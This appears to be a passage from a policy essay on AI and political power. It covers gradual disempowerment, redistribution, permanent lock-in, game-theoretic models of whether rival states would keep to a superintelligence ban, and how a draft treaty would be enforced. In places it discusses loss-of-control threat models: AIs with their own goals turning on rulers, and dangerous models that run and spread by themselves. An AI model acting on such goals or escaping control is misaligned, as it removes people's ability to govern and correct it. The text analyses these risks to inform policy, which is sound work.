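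The resource curse varies a great deal between countries, however. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under one autocrat since the 1970s. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea it fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog's explanation is that some autocrats, especially in the Gulf, built welfare states because they faced a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that such a threat would help much if AI could spot a revolt early and cheap drones could put it down.

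In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho describes how AI might undo a democracy's markets and political institutions. He says that he is deliberately exploring a worst case. In this scenario, governments desperate for growth and afraid of China exempt AI companies from ordinary rules, help to finance them and protect their secrets. The companies then buy energy suppliers, chipmakers and other firms, and raise prices for customers who have already dismissed their staff and cannot easily go back. Carvalho calls this an "AI black hole". Income-tax revenue falls just as more people need benefits, so the government has to make a deal with the AI companies, which gain a say in public spending. Meanwhile the rich, who no longer depend on other people's work, lose their reason to support public education or a basic income.

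Carvalho concedes that much of this depends on advanced AI remaining expensive. Cheap models would weaken the companies' power over everyone else, but they would not restore the value of human work. He also thinks people who compete with AI may stop learning difficult skills, causing human ability to decline.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that the gradual scenarios all assume uninterrupted technological progress while people lose their influence. Mass unemployment could cause unrest, bank failures or a collapse in demand, and any of these might stop investment in AI long before it had replaced the workforce. Carvalho himself thinks there may be no surge in growth if governments manage the change badly. But a crisis that slowed AI down could also damage democracy.

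### Whether voters could still tax the machines

Goldstein and Salib reply that if AI displaced most workers, nearly everyone would want redistribution to avoid starving, and a democratic government would have to supply it. People would spend the money they got from the state, so companies would still make what people wanted, even if machines did all the work.

How well this works depends on the size of the transfer. For example, an economy might produce 100 units a year, with 60 going to workers and 40 to the owners of capital. If AI raises output to 500 and the workers' share falls to 5%, they receive 25 units. A tax of about 7% on the owners' 475 units would bring the workers back to 60. To give them 60% of output again, the government would have to transfer 275 units, or about 58% of the owners' income. The smaller tax would prevent poverty, as long as AI companies have not driven up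 the price of land and food, but only the larger one would preserve the workers' old influence as customers. Comfortable voters might never ask for the larger tax, which is roughly the mild outcome that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

Some governments might also be unable to collect the money. Carvalho expects most of the profits to go to American and Chinese companies, which could use tax havens to avoid paying much tax elsewhere. Drago and Laine add that a country that taxed its AI companies to fund a basic income could fall behind one that did not. Voters in the country where the companies are based could overcome these problems more easily than voters in, say, Portugal or Kenya.

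People might also keep earning wages. Goldstein and Salib point out that if AI could earn $1,000 an hour designing medicines, nobody would want to waste it on bookkeeping, so people might find well-paid work as bookkeepers even if AI was better at it. This argument requires AI to be scarce and to have more valuable things to do, and it fails if AI needs the same land and energy that people need to live. Matthew Barnett, who opposes an indefinite pause, is among those who think wages could fall below what a person needs to survive. Drago and Laine cite him for several ways that could happen.

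The sharpest disagreement is over the comparison with oil states. Kulveit and colleagues say that a government funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. They cite the theory of the rentier state, a state funded by income that does not come from its people's work. Goldstein and Salib consulted the work of the economist Hazem Beblawi, who helped develop the theory, and found that it concerns income from abroad. He wrote that "the existence of an internal rent, even substantial, is not sufficient." In his standard case, a Gulf government owns the oil and needs only a few people to extract and sell it. AI companies in a liberal country would belong to citizens, who could refuse to pay their taxes or threaten to stop production.

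They are right about Beblawi, but income from a domestic data centre with fifty employees might have the same effect as income from abroad. Foreign income makes a government independent of most of its people because it can get the money without them. A government funded by the data centre would depend on the data centre's owners, who would include the general public only if enough people owned shares.

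Goldstein and Salib accept that ownership matters, and complain that *Gradual Disempowerment* says little about it. The government might own the one dominant AI, a few companies might compete, cheap models might be available to everyone, or AIs might own themselves and sell their labour. If the government owned the dominant AI, the country would look much like a Gulf oil state. If nearly everyone owned a useful model, it would look more like a country of small businesses. Redistribution could push a country toward broader ownership, since people can buy shares with the money they receive.

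They argue that concentrated ownership might not matter much either, because if one company owned all the AI, the majority could vote to seize it or regulate it heavily. Carvalho expects nearly the opposite, because such a company could withhold something the whole country needed. Which view is right probably depends on whether officials could keep the AI running after they took it over. A government that seizes an oil field can hire new engineers, but it would have more trouble with a system that only its makers understood, or that obeyed only them.

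Both sides also use Norway, which has a lot of oil and is one of the most democratic countries in the world. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries with fairly high levels of democracy beforehand avoided this. That is good evidence for Goldstein and Salib, who are mainly talking about AI that arrives in existing democracies. It is not conclusive, because oil provides only about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue. Norway still needs its other taxpayers, and Norwegians still serve as its police officers, judges and soldiers. The study could not test whether a democracy can survive when its government has no practical need for people.

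Retired people are perhaps a better guide to the effect of losing only work. They do little paid work and almost no military service, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to cut their pensions because they vote. This suggests that votes can protect people who have no economic power, because officials send out the payments, judges hear complaints, and soldiers would probably not help a president who cancelled an election. Replacing human soldiers and officials therefore looks more dangerous for democracy than eliminating jobs. If automated police obeyed the president alone, elections would depend on the president's goodwill. But votes might stay effective even in a country where hardly anyone worked if the police obeyed the law and needed approval from a court or legislature before acting against citizens.

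Even then, Kulveit and colleagues worry that politicians might ask AI which laws to pass, how to draft them and what existing law means, so that an election would replace the politicians but leave the advice the same. Redistribution, even if it worked, would also make people dependent on the state for their whole income. A worker who quarrels with an employer can look for another, but someone who lives on a national payment has no alternative if officials threaten to stop it, so the payment would need very strong legal protection. Goldstein and Salib have shown that a democracy would have both the motive and the means to share AI's wealth, but not that the public could still enforce the arrangement twenty years later if the government wanted to end it.

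### Whether anyone could make their rule permanent

Human regimes change partly because rulers die, their successors disagree, and later generations read the founding texts differently. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that human-level AI could remove these sources of change. A computer can keep exact copies of a program, compare them and restore one that has drifted. A government run by such programs could in principle keep pursuing its founders' values for an extremely long time. The term for this is lock-in, which means that nobody can change the values or the rulers any longer.

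The argument assumes that no outsider can overthrow the arrangement, so it supposes a "dominant institution" with uncontested military and economic power and plenty of AI. Such an institution could form without conquest if most of the world's powers agreed to set it up, give it a detailed set of goals and let it defend itself. Groups with different values could each get part of what they wanted, and they could trust the bargain because the AI had been built to carry it out.

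Goldstein and Salib answer that no institution in history has met this description. They think the important question is how one could arise, which is more about politics than computers. Regular elections, separated powers and individual rights all exist partly to stop any one group from becoming dominant. People in such a system can already make binding deals through contracts and legislation, and it is unclear why they would want a deal that nobody could ever revise. Goldstein and Salib also doubt that AIs would keep a tyrant in power, because AIs with their own goals might come into conflict with him and want some of his wealth.

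History is weak evidence here because no institution has ever had a superintelligence. Goldstein and Salib see no obvious path from advanced AI in a liberal democracy to a dominant institution, but the story about DARPA describes a fairly simple path. Someone who rejects that story because rivals would catch up or insiders would refuse can also reject most of the worry about lock-in. The history of earlier empires will seem irrelevant to anyone who believes the story. The hope that AIs would turn against a tyrant is not very comforting either, since it relies on people having failed to control those AIs.

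They also suggest that lock-in might be compatible with a good future, because well-governed markets can make selfish people useful to one another whatever their values. They concede that this is less convincing if a good life consists of particular things, such as friendship or art, that the locked-in values might neglect. The suggestion also fits badly with their argument that democracy is good at correcting mistakes, since nobody could correct a locked-in government. An international agency with enough power to enforce a ban forever could create the same problem, which is similar to Bryan Caplan's fear about world government.

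### Too much government or too little

In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Seb Krier think AI could ruin free societies in opposite ways. They start from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that liberty exists only in a "narrow corridor" where the state and society are about equally strong. Above the corridor is the despotic Leviathan, a state strong enough to crush opposition, and below it is the absent Leviathan, a state too weak to keep order or protect anyone's rights. In *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026), Britain and the United States are inside the corridor, China left it for despotism after 1949 and Iran after 1979, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo has had an absent Leviathan for most of its history.

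The corridor is narrow because officials and citizens both keep trying to gain power, and new technology can suddenly help one side. Factories, for example, brought together many workers, who could organise and were hard to suppress. Democratic governments adapted with social insurance and formal bargaining between unions and employers.

AI could strengthen governments and private groups at the same time. A government can regulate only what it can measure, which is why it keeps birth registers and demands company accounts. With AI, it could analyse huge streams of data in real time and predict what particular people would do. Bullock and colleagues think this could lead to despotism. But private groups could also use thousands of AI agents to organise themselves, outperform public agencies and perhaps overwhelm them, which Bullock and colleagues think could lead to a state that people no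 longer obey or respect.

A theory that predicts either too much government or too little is hard to prove wrong, and the paper does not say which is more likely in a given country. The theory is still useful for judging remedies. *By Strong Default* suggests that spreading AI widely might prevent a dictatorship, but in a country with a weak state this could help militias and criminals more than voters. Keeping AI in a few supervised data centres would have the opposite risks. A government that wanted to stay in the corridor would have to watch for both kinds of risk, and might need to change its policy as the technology changed.

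### A ban or new institutions

People who accept some of these arguments still disagree about what to do. Anthony Aguirre and Andrea Miotti want to ban superintelligence. It seems sensible not to build a superintelligence if nobody knows how to keep its owner under control. Aguirre would also ban AGI, which would do more about gradual disempowerment than banning superintelligence alone, because AI could replace most workers and soldiers without being superintelligent. Even that might not be enough, since narrow tools can also replace many people.

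Others would rather redesign institutions. Bullock and colleagues want human oversight inside automated agencies, technology that protects privacy and new ways for citizens to take part in government. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the problem first, for instance by tracking AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. They would also limit how much influence AI can accumulate and strengthen human control. They admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment, and supporters of a ban could fairly cite that admission in their favor.

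Drago and Laine come closest to opposing a ban outright. They reject the idea that society's only choice is between speeding technology up and slowing it down. They propose strengthening defences against attacks and engineered diseases, spreading AI that makes ordinary people more productive, and bringing political institutions closer to the public. They argue that better defences would also weaken the case for putting AI under central control. Drago discussed this tension between centralised safety and democracy in *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025), a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, one of the main organisations behind the call for a ban.

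The two programmes are hard to combine fully. A ban is easiest to enforce when a few companies own the large computers and inspectors know where those computers are. Drago and Laine want as many people as possible to control capable AI, so that every company and government needs them. A country could do some of both by sharing weak models freely and restricting strong ones, but it would have to keep revising which models count as strong.

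Carvalho thinks policymakers would not contain AI even if they could, because they are counting on it for the growth that will pay for pensions and health care. He recommends competition policy and changes to political institutions. But governments that won't slow AI companies down for fear of losing that growth might be nearly as reluctant to break them up.

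## Whether states would have reason to keep to a ban

A government that hopes AI will pay for its pensions might still give up superintelligence if its rivals did the same. Whether it would keep its word is less certain, because no court or police force can make a powerful state honour a treaty. Agreements between rivals last more easily when neither side can do better by breaking them alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. The rivals need no goodwill towards each other if each expects to lose by cheating.

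### Why a rival might cheat

This condition fails for tax havens, which Matthew Barnett uses as a comparison. Suppose two countries each have 100 units of capital and tax it at 20%, collecting 20 apiece. If one cuts its rate to 12% and all the capital moves there, it collects 24 and the other collects nothing. The other country then does better to match the cut, and both end up with 12. This is a prisoner's dilemma: both countries would prefer to keep the high rate, but each gains by cutting its own, whatever the other does. Governments have tried more than once to get rid of tax havens and failed, and Barnett expects AI to offer countries far more than tax havens do.

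The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, made a similar argument against the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. It pointed to Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion on the way to superintelligence, and warned that an American halt would "hand an enormous advantage to China" (cited in Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*). Muhammad Amir (2026), in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, thinks the main obstacle is a lack of trust. Each country would have to slow down today without being able to confirm that its rival had done so, and he expects a freeze to fail as soon as one side suspects the other.

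Unlike a tax haven, however, a country that built a superintelligence it could not control would risk destroying itself along with other countries. How tempted leaders are to cheat therefore depends on how dangerous they think the technology is.

### A model of two rivals

Roussel and colleagues, most of them philosophers, built a game-theoretic model around this point. Two of the group, including Anthony Aguirre, work with the Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement. In the model, two states each choose once whether to race or pause, and one of them eventually builds a superintelligence. If the builder keeps control, it gets a payoff of 1 and the other state gets 1 − *W*. If it loses control, both states get −*C*.

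*W* is the winner's advantage, which ranges from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything. *C* measures how bad losing control would be, so a *C* of 3 means that it is three times as bad as a safe win is good. The capability gap, Δ, measures how far ahead the leader is, and the uncertainty, σ, determines how often the weaker side wins despite the gap. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability *P* = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is one half when they are level.

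A state that races gains speed but accepts a 15% risk of losing control if it wins, while a state that pauses takes no such risk. If its rival pauses, a state multiplies its odds of winning by e^*B* by racing, where *B* = 0.15/σ.

When *C* is high enough, both states pause. When it is low, both race, even if both would have preferred a mutual pause. In between, each pauses if it trusts the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race. A fourth outcome is possible only if the capability gap is large: the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, and the laggard races because taking risks is its best chance of catching up.

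As an example, suppose the states are level, the winner takes everything and σ is 0.2. *B* is then 0.75, and a state that races against a pausing rival wins about 68% of the time. The appendix to the paper gives these payoffs:

| Cost of losing control (*C*) | Both pause | Race while rival pauses | Pause while rival races | Both race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.35 | Both race |
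| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.20 | Depends on trust |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.02 | −0.03 | Both pause |

When *C* is 0.5, a state whose rival pauses gets 0.53 by racing and 0.50 by pausing. It also does better by racing if its rival races, so both race and each gets 0.35, as in the tax example. When *C* is 1.5, a state no longer gains by cheating on a mutual pause, but it will still race if it expects its rival to race. When *C* is 3, pausing is better whatever the rival does, so the pause is stable even between states that distrust each other completely.

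If its rival pauses, a state does better by racing until *C* reaches (*W*/0.15)(1 − e^(−*B*))(1 − *P*) − 1, which is 0.76 here. If its rival races, the state does better by racing too until *C* reaches (0.85*W*/0.15)(e^*B* − 1)(1 − *P*) − 1, which is 2.16 here.

A smaller prize makes a pause easier. If *W* falls to 0.7, the thresholds drop to 0.23 and 1.22. More certainty about who will win makes a pause harder, because a small gain in speed is then more likely to decide the race. If σ falls to 0.1, the thresholds rise to 1.59 and 8.86.

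A capability gap can also make the trailing state less willing to pause. Suppose σ is 0.2 again, but one state is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time if both make the same choice. With a *C* of 1.5, the trailing state can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 22% by racing, which is worth the risk. It will join a mutual pause only if *C* is above about 2.1, compared with 0.76 for two equal states. So if the United States widened its lead over China by restricting chip exports, China could become less willing to pause.

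### How much depends on what leaders believe

The model shows that self-interest does not always favour a race. It is much weaker evidence that a real ban would last, partly because it has only two players and one decision. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more countries would make a pause harder to sustain. They also point out that real governments would make a series of decisions, and might pause until they had more to gain from getting ahead than from further safety work. The model also leaves out the option of continuing development while spending more on safety, which is roughly what many governments say they want to do.

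The 15% risk is a judgement based on surveys. In one, between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. In an older survey, the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31%. These are estimates of the danger from AI in general, but the model assumes that a pause would remove all of it.

The same figure also determines how much speed a racing state gains. In the worked example, raising the risk to 30% therefore raises the upper threshold from 2.16 to about 3.1, even though the added risk should make racing less attractive. Keeping the original gain in speed and lowering only the risk separates the two effects. If leaders thought racing carried a 1% risk, they would abandon a mutual pause unless *C* was above about 25, and they would pause against a racing rival only if it was above about 54. A leader who thinks human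 extinction is a hundred times as bad as winning is good would still pause, but one who expects a serious but survivable accident would not.

The two governments may also disagree about *C*. If one puts it at 3 and the other at 0.5, the first will pause whatever the other does, and the second will race. The cautious government then gets a payoff of only 0.02 by its own estimate. A campaign that convinced Washington but not Beijing, or the reverse, could therefore produce a one-sided pause, which is what critics of a national ban expect.

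Roussel and colleagues argue that leaders are becoming more worried. They cite a 2023 open letter with over 30,000 signatures, polls of the American public, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed that year at Bletchley Park in England. This is reasonable evidence that researchers and voters are concerned, but a president can share some of that concern and still think falling behind is more dangerous.

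The biggest difficulty in applying the worked example to a permanent ban is that it assumes one state still wins when both pause. Its payoff of 0.50 comes from an even chance of building a safe superintelligence and taking the whole prize. This is a reasonable model of a slower, more careful race, and perhaps of the temporary prohibition in the Statement. Under the permanent ban in the Sanders–Casar bill, neither country would ever win the prize, so each would compare cheating with the value of the status quo.

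### Catching a cheat in time

Aarne and Petrie (2025) model such an agreement in *Part III* of a series on AI chips that can prove how their owners use them. If both sides keep to the agreement, the existing balance of power continues, an outcome given a value of 1. If one side cheats, the other leaves the agreement as soon as it notices, and the two sides race. Let *V* be the value of winning the race, *d* the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and *p* the chance that the first to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe. Losing the race and catastrophe both count as zero. The expected value of cheating is then *V*(1 − *d*)*p*, so a side does better by keeping to the agreement if *V*(1 − *d*)*p* < 1.

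Aarne and Petrie suggest that winning a race might be worth 1.5 times as much as the present balance (*V* = 1.5), and that a race might carry a 10% chance of catastrophe (*d* = 0.1). The agreement is then stable as long as the first state to cheat has less than about a 74% chance of winning. If the other side notices at once and resumes work, that chance stays near 50%, and cheating is worth only about 0.68 times as much as the present balance. If the cheating state has two years' head start and a 90% chance of winning, cheating is worth about 1.2 times as much, and the agreement fails. If *d* is higher than 1 − 1/*V*, or one third in this example, even a state that is sure to win does better by keeping to the agreement. The paper gives this cut-off as 1/*V*, which does not follow from its own condition for stability.

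A state therefore has to discover a violation quickly and be able to respond quickly. Inspectors could help with discovery, as could chips that report how they are used, although the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme for years after signing a treaty that banned such weapons. To respond quickly, a country needs working data centres and people who know how to use them.

Aarne and Petrie therefore prefer chips that only provide evidence of forbidden training to chips that physically block it, although blocking sounds safer. If one country secretly found a way around the lock, it would pull ahead while its rivals' chips stayed locked. If the chips only provide evidence, every country can abandon the agreement at once. But such an agreement could collapse very suddenly, with huge numbers of chips immediately returned to dangerous work.

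A deep and lasting ban could weaken the threat to resume the race if another country cheats. After twenty years of the restrictions on research that Yudkowsky and Soares propose, a country that had complied might have few people left who could restart a programme, so a country that had cheated would have a long lead. Governments could keep teams and computers in reserve, but this would be expensive, and to a suspicious rival it would look very much like preparation to cheat. A deep ban would therefore depend more on early detection, or on punishments other than resuming the race.

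The result is also sensitive to the size of the prize, *V*. Aarne and Petrie say that *V* would be between 2 and 10 if states valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size. With a *V* of 10 and only an even chance of winning, a state would cheat unless it thought the risk of catastrophe was above 80%. They also admit that a government would probably rather lose to other humans than be destroyed by AI, so treating the two as equally bad makes cheating look less attractive than it is.

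A leading country might refuse to join. If it already had an 80% chance of winning, then with the same values for *V* and *d* it could expect 1.08 from the race and only 1 from the agreement. Its rival could make up the difference with concessions, for example on trade. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the laggard is more likely to spoil a pause, because the leader expects to win slowly and safely. In this model, the leader is more likely to be the obstacle, because the agreement takes away its lead. A permanent ban would be closer to this model.

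### The threat of force

Threats could also deter cheating. In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that leaders who understood superintelligence would want to join a ban because they feared for their own lives. They think a government might cheat if it imagined a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They want the major powers to warn such a government that any attempt to build superintelligence would be treated as a threat to their survival. If the government went ahead anyway, Yudkowsky and Soares would accept military force and even war.

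The formula from Aarne and Petrie gives some support to both halves of this. If the chance of catastrophe is 95%, cheating is worth less than keeping to the ban, even when winning is worth ten times the present balance. If the chance is 5%, winning is worth 1.5 times the present balance and the cheat has a 75% chance of success, cheating is worth about 1.07 times the present balance, slightly more than keeping to the ban. If the other powers also have an even chance of destroying the project before it finishes, the value of cheating halves and the agreement is stable again.

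Yudkowsky and Soares cite the limited American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. If the United States bombed a Chinese data centre, or China an American one, it would risk a nuclear war, and each government might reasonably doubt that the other would dare. Force is therefore more useful for keeping smaller countries in a ban than for holding its two most important members to it. Strikes may also have to be repeated. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Trump was still telling Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, that Iran must not get a nuclear weapon.

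Mistakes are another danger. Suppose there are 1,000 large data centres in the world and five are training a forbidden system. If intelligence agencies identify all five but also wrongly suspect 1% of the others, they will have about fifteen targets, ten of which are not breaking the ban. Inspectors could visit before anyone attacked, but a government might refuse them either to hide a violation or to protect military secrets. Fear of attack would also give a cheating state reason to bury its computers and finish quickly, which would give its enemies reason to strike on weaker evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares want the powers to make their threats very clear to avoid miscalculation. That would help, but an enemy that understands a threat may still think it is a bluff.

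### What governments said in late 2026

Neither the United States nor China has proposed banning superintelligence. News reports can suggest otherwise because the Trump administration calls AI in general "super intelligence", or SI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments on the agreement Trump and Xi reached in Washington in September. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for the two countries to report SI incidents to each other. The Chinese State Council described the same arrangements but called the technology AI.

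The US-China dialogue would let the two countries compare ways of testing advanced models before release. It includes no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, as *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported.

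He went further on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said its bad elements needed careful management. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI". IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relied on reports from the White House press pool, has "robust" instead of "globalist". If he said "robust", he was rejecting strict rules at home as well as international ones. Either wording would rule out a treaty banning superintelligence.

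China's public position is friendlier to international rules. In Shenzhen, Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on security risks and keep AI under human control, and in July he had asked for shared governance rules and technical standards. However, EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism. Xi also told the summit that AI was one of the engines of growth and urged countries to use more of it.

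The country that is ahead rejects international rules and the one behind asks for them, which is roughly what one would expect if a ban threatened the leader's advantage. But China gives up very little by asking while the United States refuses, so Xi's speeches are weak evidence that China would accept inspectors. Ng reports that the two countries are still disputing AI chips and export controls.

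Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said after the Shenzhen meeting that Trump and Xi had agreed neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. He also said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Earlier that week, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

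The agreement on military decisions and the channel for incidents resemble what Amir recommends in place of a pause. He thinks a country benefits from keeping humans in charge of lethal force, and from being able to call its rival in a crisis, whatever the rival does. That is probably true of the channel but less clear for weapons, because a country that let AI fire without waiting for a human might defeat one that did not in a battle. Neither measure limits what anyone may build, and the channel would reveal a secret training run only if the country responsible chose to report it.

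The United Nations could not impose a ban on the United States or China, because both can veto binding resolutions in the Security Council. The General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments in 2025, but neither can make binding rules. Maura Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that technology executives nevertheless urged the UN to act in September 2026. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they still have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.

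## Whether enforcement would grow more intrusive over time

If the United States and China agreed to ban superintelligence, they would have to enforce the ban on companies, universities and private citizens. The most detailed enforcement plan is the draft treaty that four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Peter Barnett, published in November 2025. The treaty would at first mainly affect chipmakers, data centre owners and AI researchers. Whether officials would later have to watch ordinary people depends on how quickly dangerous AI becomes cheaper to build during the ban. Estimates of how quickly this is happening now vary widely.

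### Whom the draft treaty would watch

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what it took to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024. That limit is a tenth of the level at which the Sanders–Casar pause would begin and a thousandth of Aguirre's hard limit. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that already exceeded the limit in mid-2025, but could not retrain one with more than 10²³ FLOP.

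Inspectors can check these limits only if they know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would have to make sure any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s was in a facility it had declared. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. They could perform 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Inspectors could stay on site, install cameras, measure electricity use and repeat some of the work to check whether the owner had described it honestly.

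Very few individuals own enough hardware to exceed the limit, but a university department might, because three standard eight-chip servers in one building are over it. The drafters want owners to move small clusters into a manageable number of facilities. They don't estimate how many, but they point out that international inspectors already monitor over 700 nuclear facilities. Monitoring hundreds of permanent sites therefore seems feasible, although officials would first have to trace many more small clusters through sales records, compulsory reporting and some police work.

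Chip production would involve far fewer places. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three factories can run the process behind most AI chips. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three firms make most of the special memory that AI chips need. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre. China's growing chip industry would add factories to inspect, but hardly anyone outside the industry would meet an inspector.

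The limits on research would affect more people. The treaty would restrict work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and work on better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would stay legal. Officials could interview people who used to do restricted work and track where they went next. The draft counts about 5,000 researchers at the leading AI companies, of whom the essential ones probably number in the hundreds. Watching those people would be a modest task for an intelligence agency. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, around a million work for the relevant hardware companies, and somewhere between a few million and tens of millions know the basics of AI. The draft lets governments decide how many of these groups to monitor.

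A member that suspected a secret project could ask for a "challenge inspection". The accused country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in, but would not have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. The treaty's Executive Council would have to approve each one unanimously. Its original members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself, which is a serious weakness. The other would then have to rely on informers and its own spies and satellites.

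### Which losses of control would be permanent

Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* starts from much the same system and describes fifteen pathways, in four groups, that could make it unworkable. It also rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Owners defeat the monitoring of chips | Governments lose track of existing chips; they lose track of new production | None |
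| Training limits | None | Developers can train across scattered small clusters; research restrictions fail | Methods keep improving; new kinds of AI need far less training |
| Dangerous models | None | None | Someone builds one; someone releases one; someone releases one that can run and spread by itself |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody punishes violations | Society comes to depend on AI; power shifts between countries | None |

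The five almost irreversible pathways involve knowledge or software. A government can seize chips, but it cannot make researchers forget a method, and it cannot prove to a rival that it has deleted every copy of a model. Developers routinely make many copies of a model while training it, and the largest downloadable models take up only about a terabyte.

Peter Barnett judges that eight of the other fourteen pathways could lead directly to someone building a dangerous model. He counts a model as dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe, substantially help to build a model that could, or be modified to do either. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a handful can run it afterwards, so inspectors could no longer concentrate on large data centres once a dangerous model existed.

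The table is more useful for setting priorities than for estimating how likely governments are to lose control, because the ratings are his own judgements and he gives no probabilities. A government can probably recover from neglecting to monitor chips for a year, but probably not from allowing the release of a dangerous model. Some of his advice would also have drawbacks before any ban began. He suggests selling fewer AI chips directly to small buyers and encouraging them to rent computing power instead. That would make chips easier to track, but it would leave those customers dependent on a few large companies.

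### How quickly computing would get cheap again

If a ban made computing ten times as expensive, for instance by restricting the supply of chips, falling prices would cancel the increase in about seven to ten years at the historical rate. Matthew Barnett notes in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that the price of computing has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945, and it takes about 3.3 halvings to cancel a tenfold increase.

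AI chips have recently improved faster than that. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks industry trends, reported in November 2026 that their performance per dollar had grown by 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, better chips would cancel out a tenfold increase in under six years. The longer-term growth rate is similar. According to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the chip the company launched in 2016.

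These figures come from a period when companies were competing to sell chips for ever larger training runs. The draft treaty would forbid research on better AI chips and could cap annual production. Existing chips would also wear out, usually within a few years. If those rules held, the price might fall much more slowly, or even rise.

Better training methods are harder to control than chips, which can be counted as they leave the factory. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *g* each year, it will fall 1,000-fold in ln 1,000 / ln *g* years. A system that once needed 10,000 chips would then need ten, so somebody could train it without exceeding the treaty's 16-chip limit.

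Researchers disagree about *g*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by a large group of experts, puts the improvement at roughly 2- to 6-fold a year. The usual figure is 3-fold, which Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 from language models released up to 2023. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used models from 2023 to 2025. It found a median of 16-fold and a weighted average of about 60-fold, but forecast about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives its author's best guess as 10-fold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, argues that core learning methods have improved by only about 30% a year since 2018.

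| Yearly fall in computation needed | Estimate | Time for a 1,000-fold fall | Time until one chip can do the work of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, core methods only | 26 years | 11 years |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues | 6 years | 2.5 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI essay, author's best guess | 3 years | 14 months |
| 60-fold | MIRI, highest figure | 20 months | 8 months |

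The last column shows how soon officials might have to lower the limit from 16 chips to one if 16 was only just strict enough at the start. The drafters left some margin by setting the training limit below the level they expected to be dangerous, but at a rate of 10-fold a year, a hundredfold margin would last only two years.

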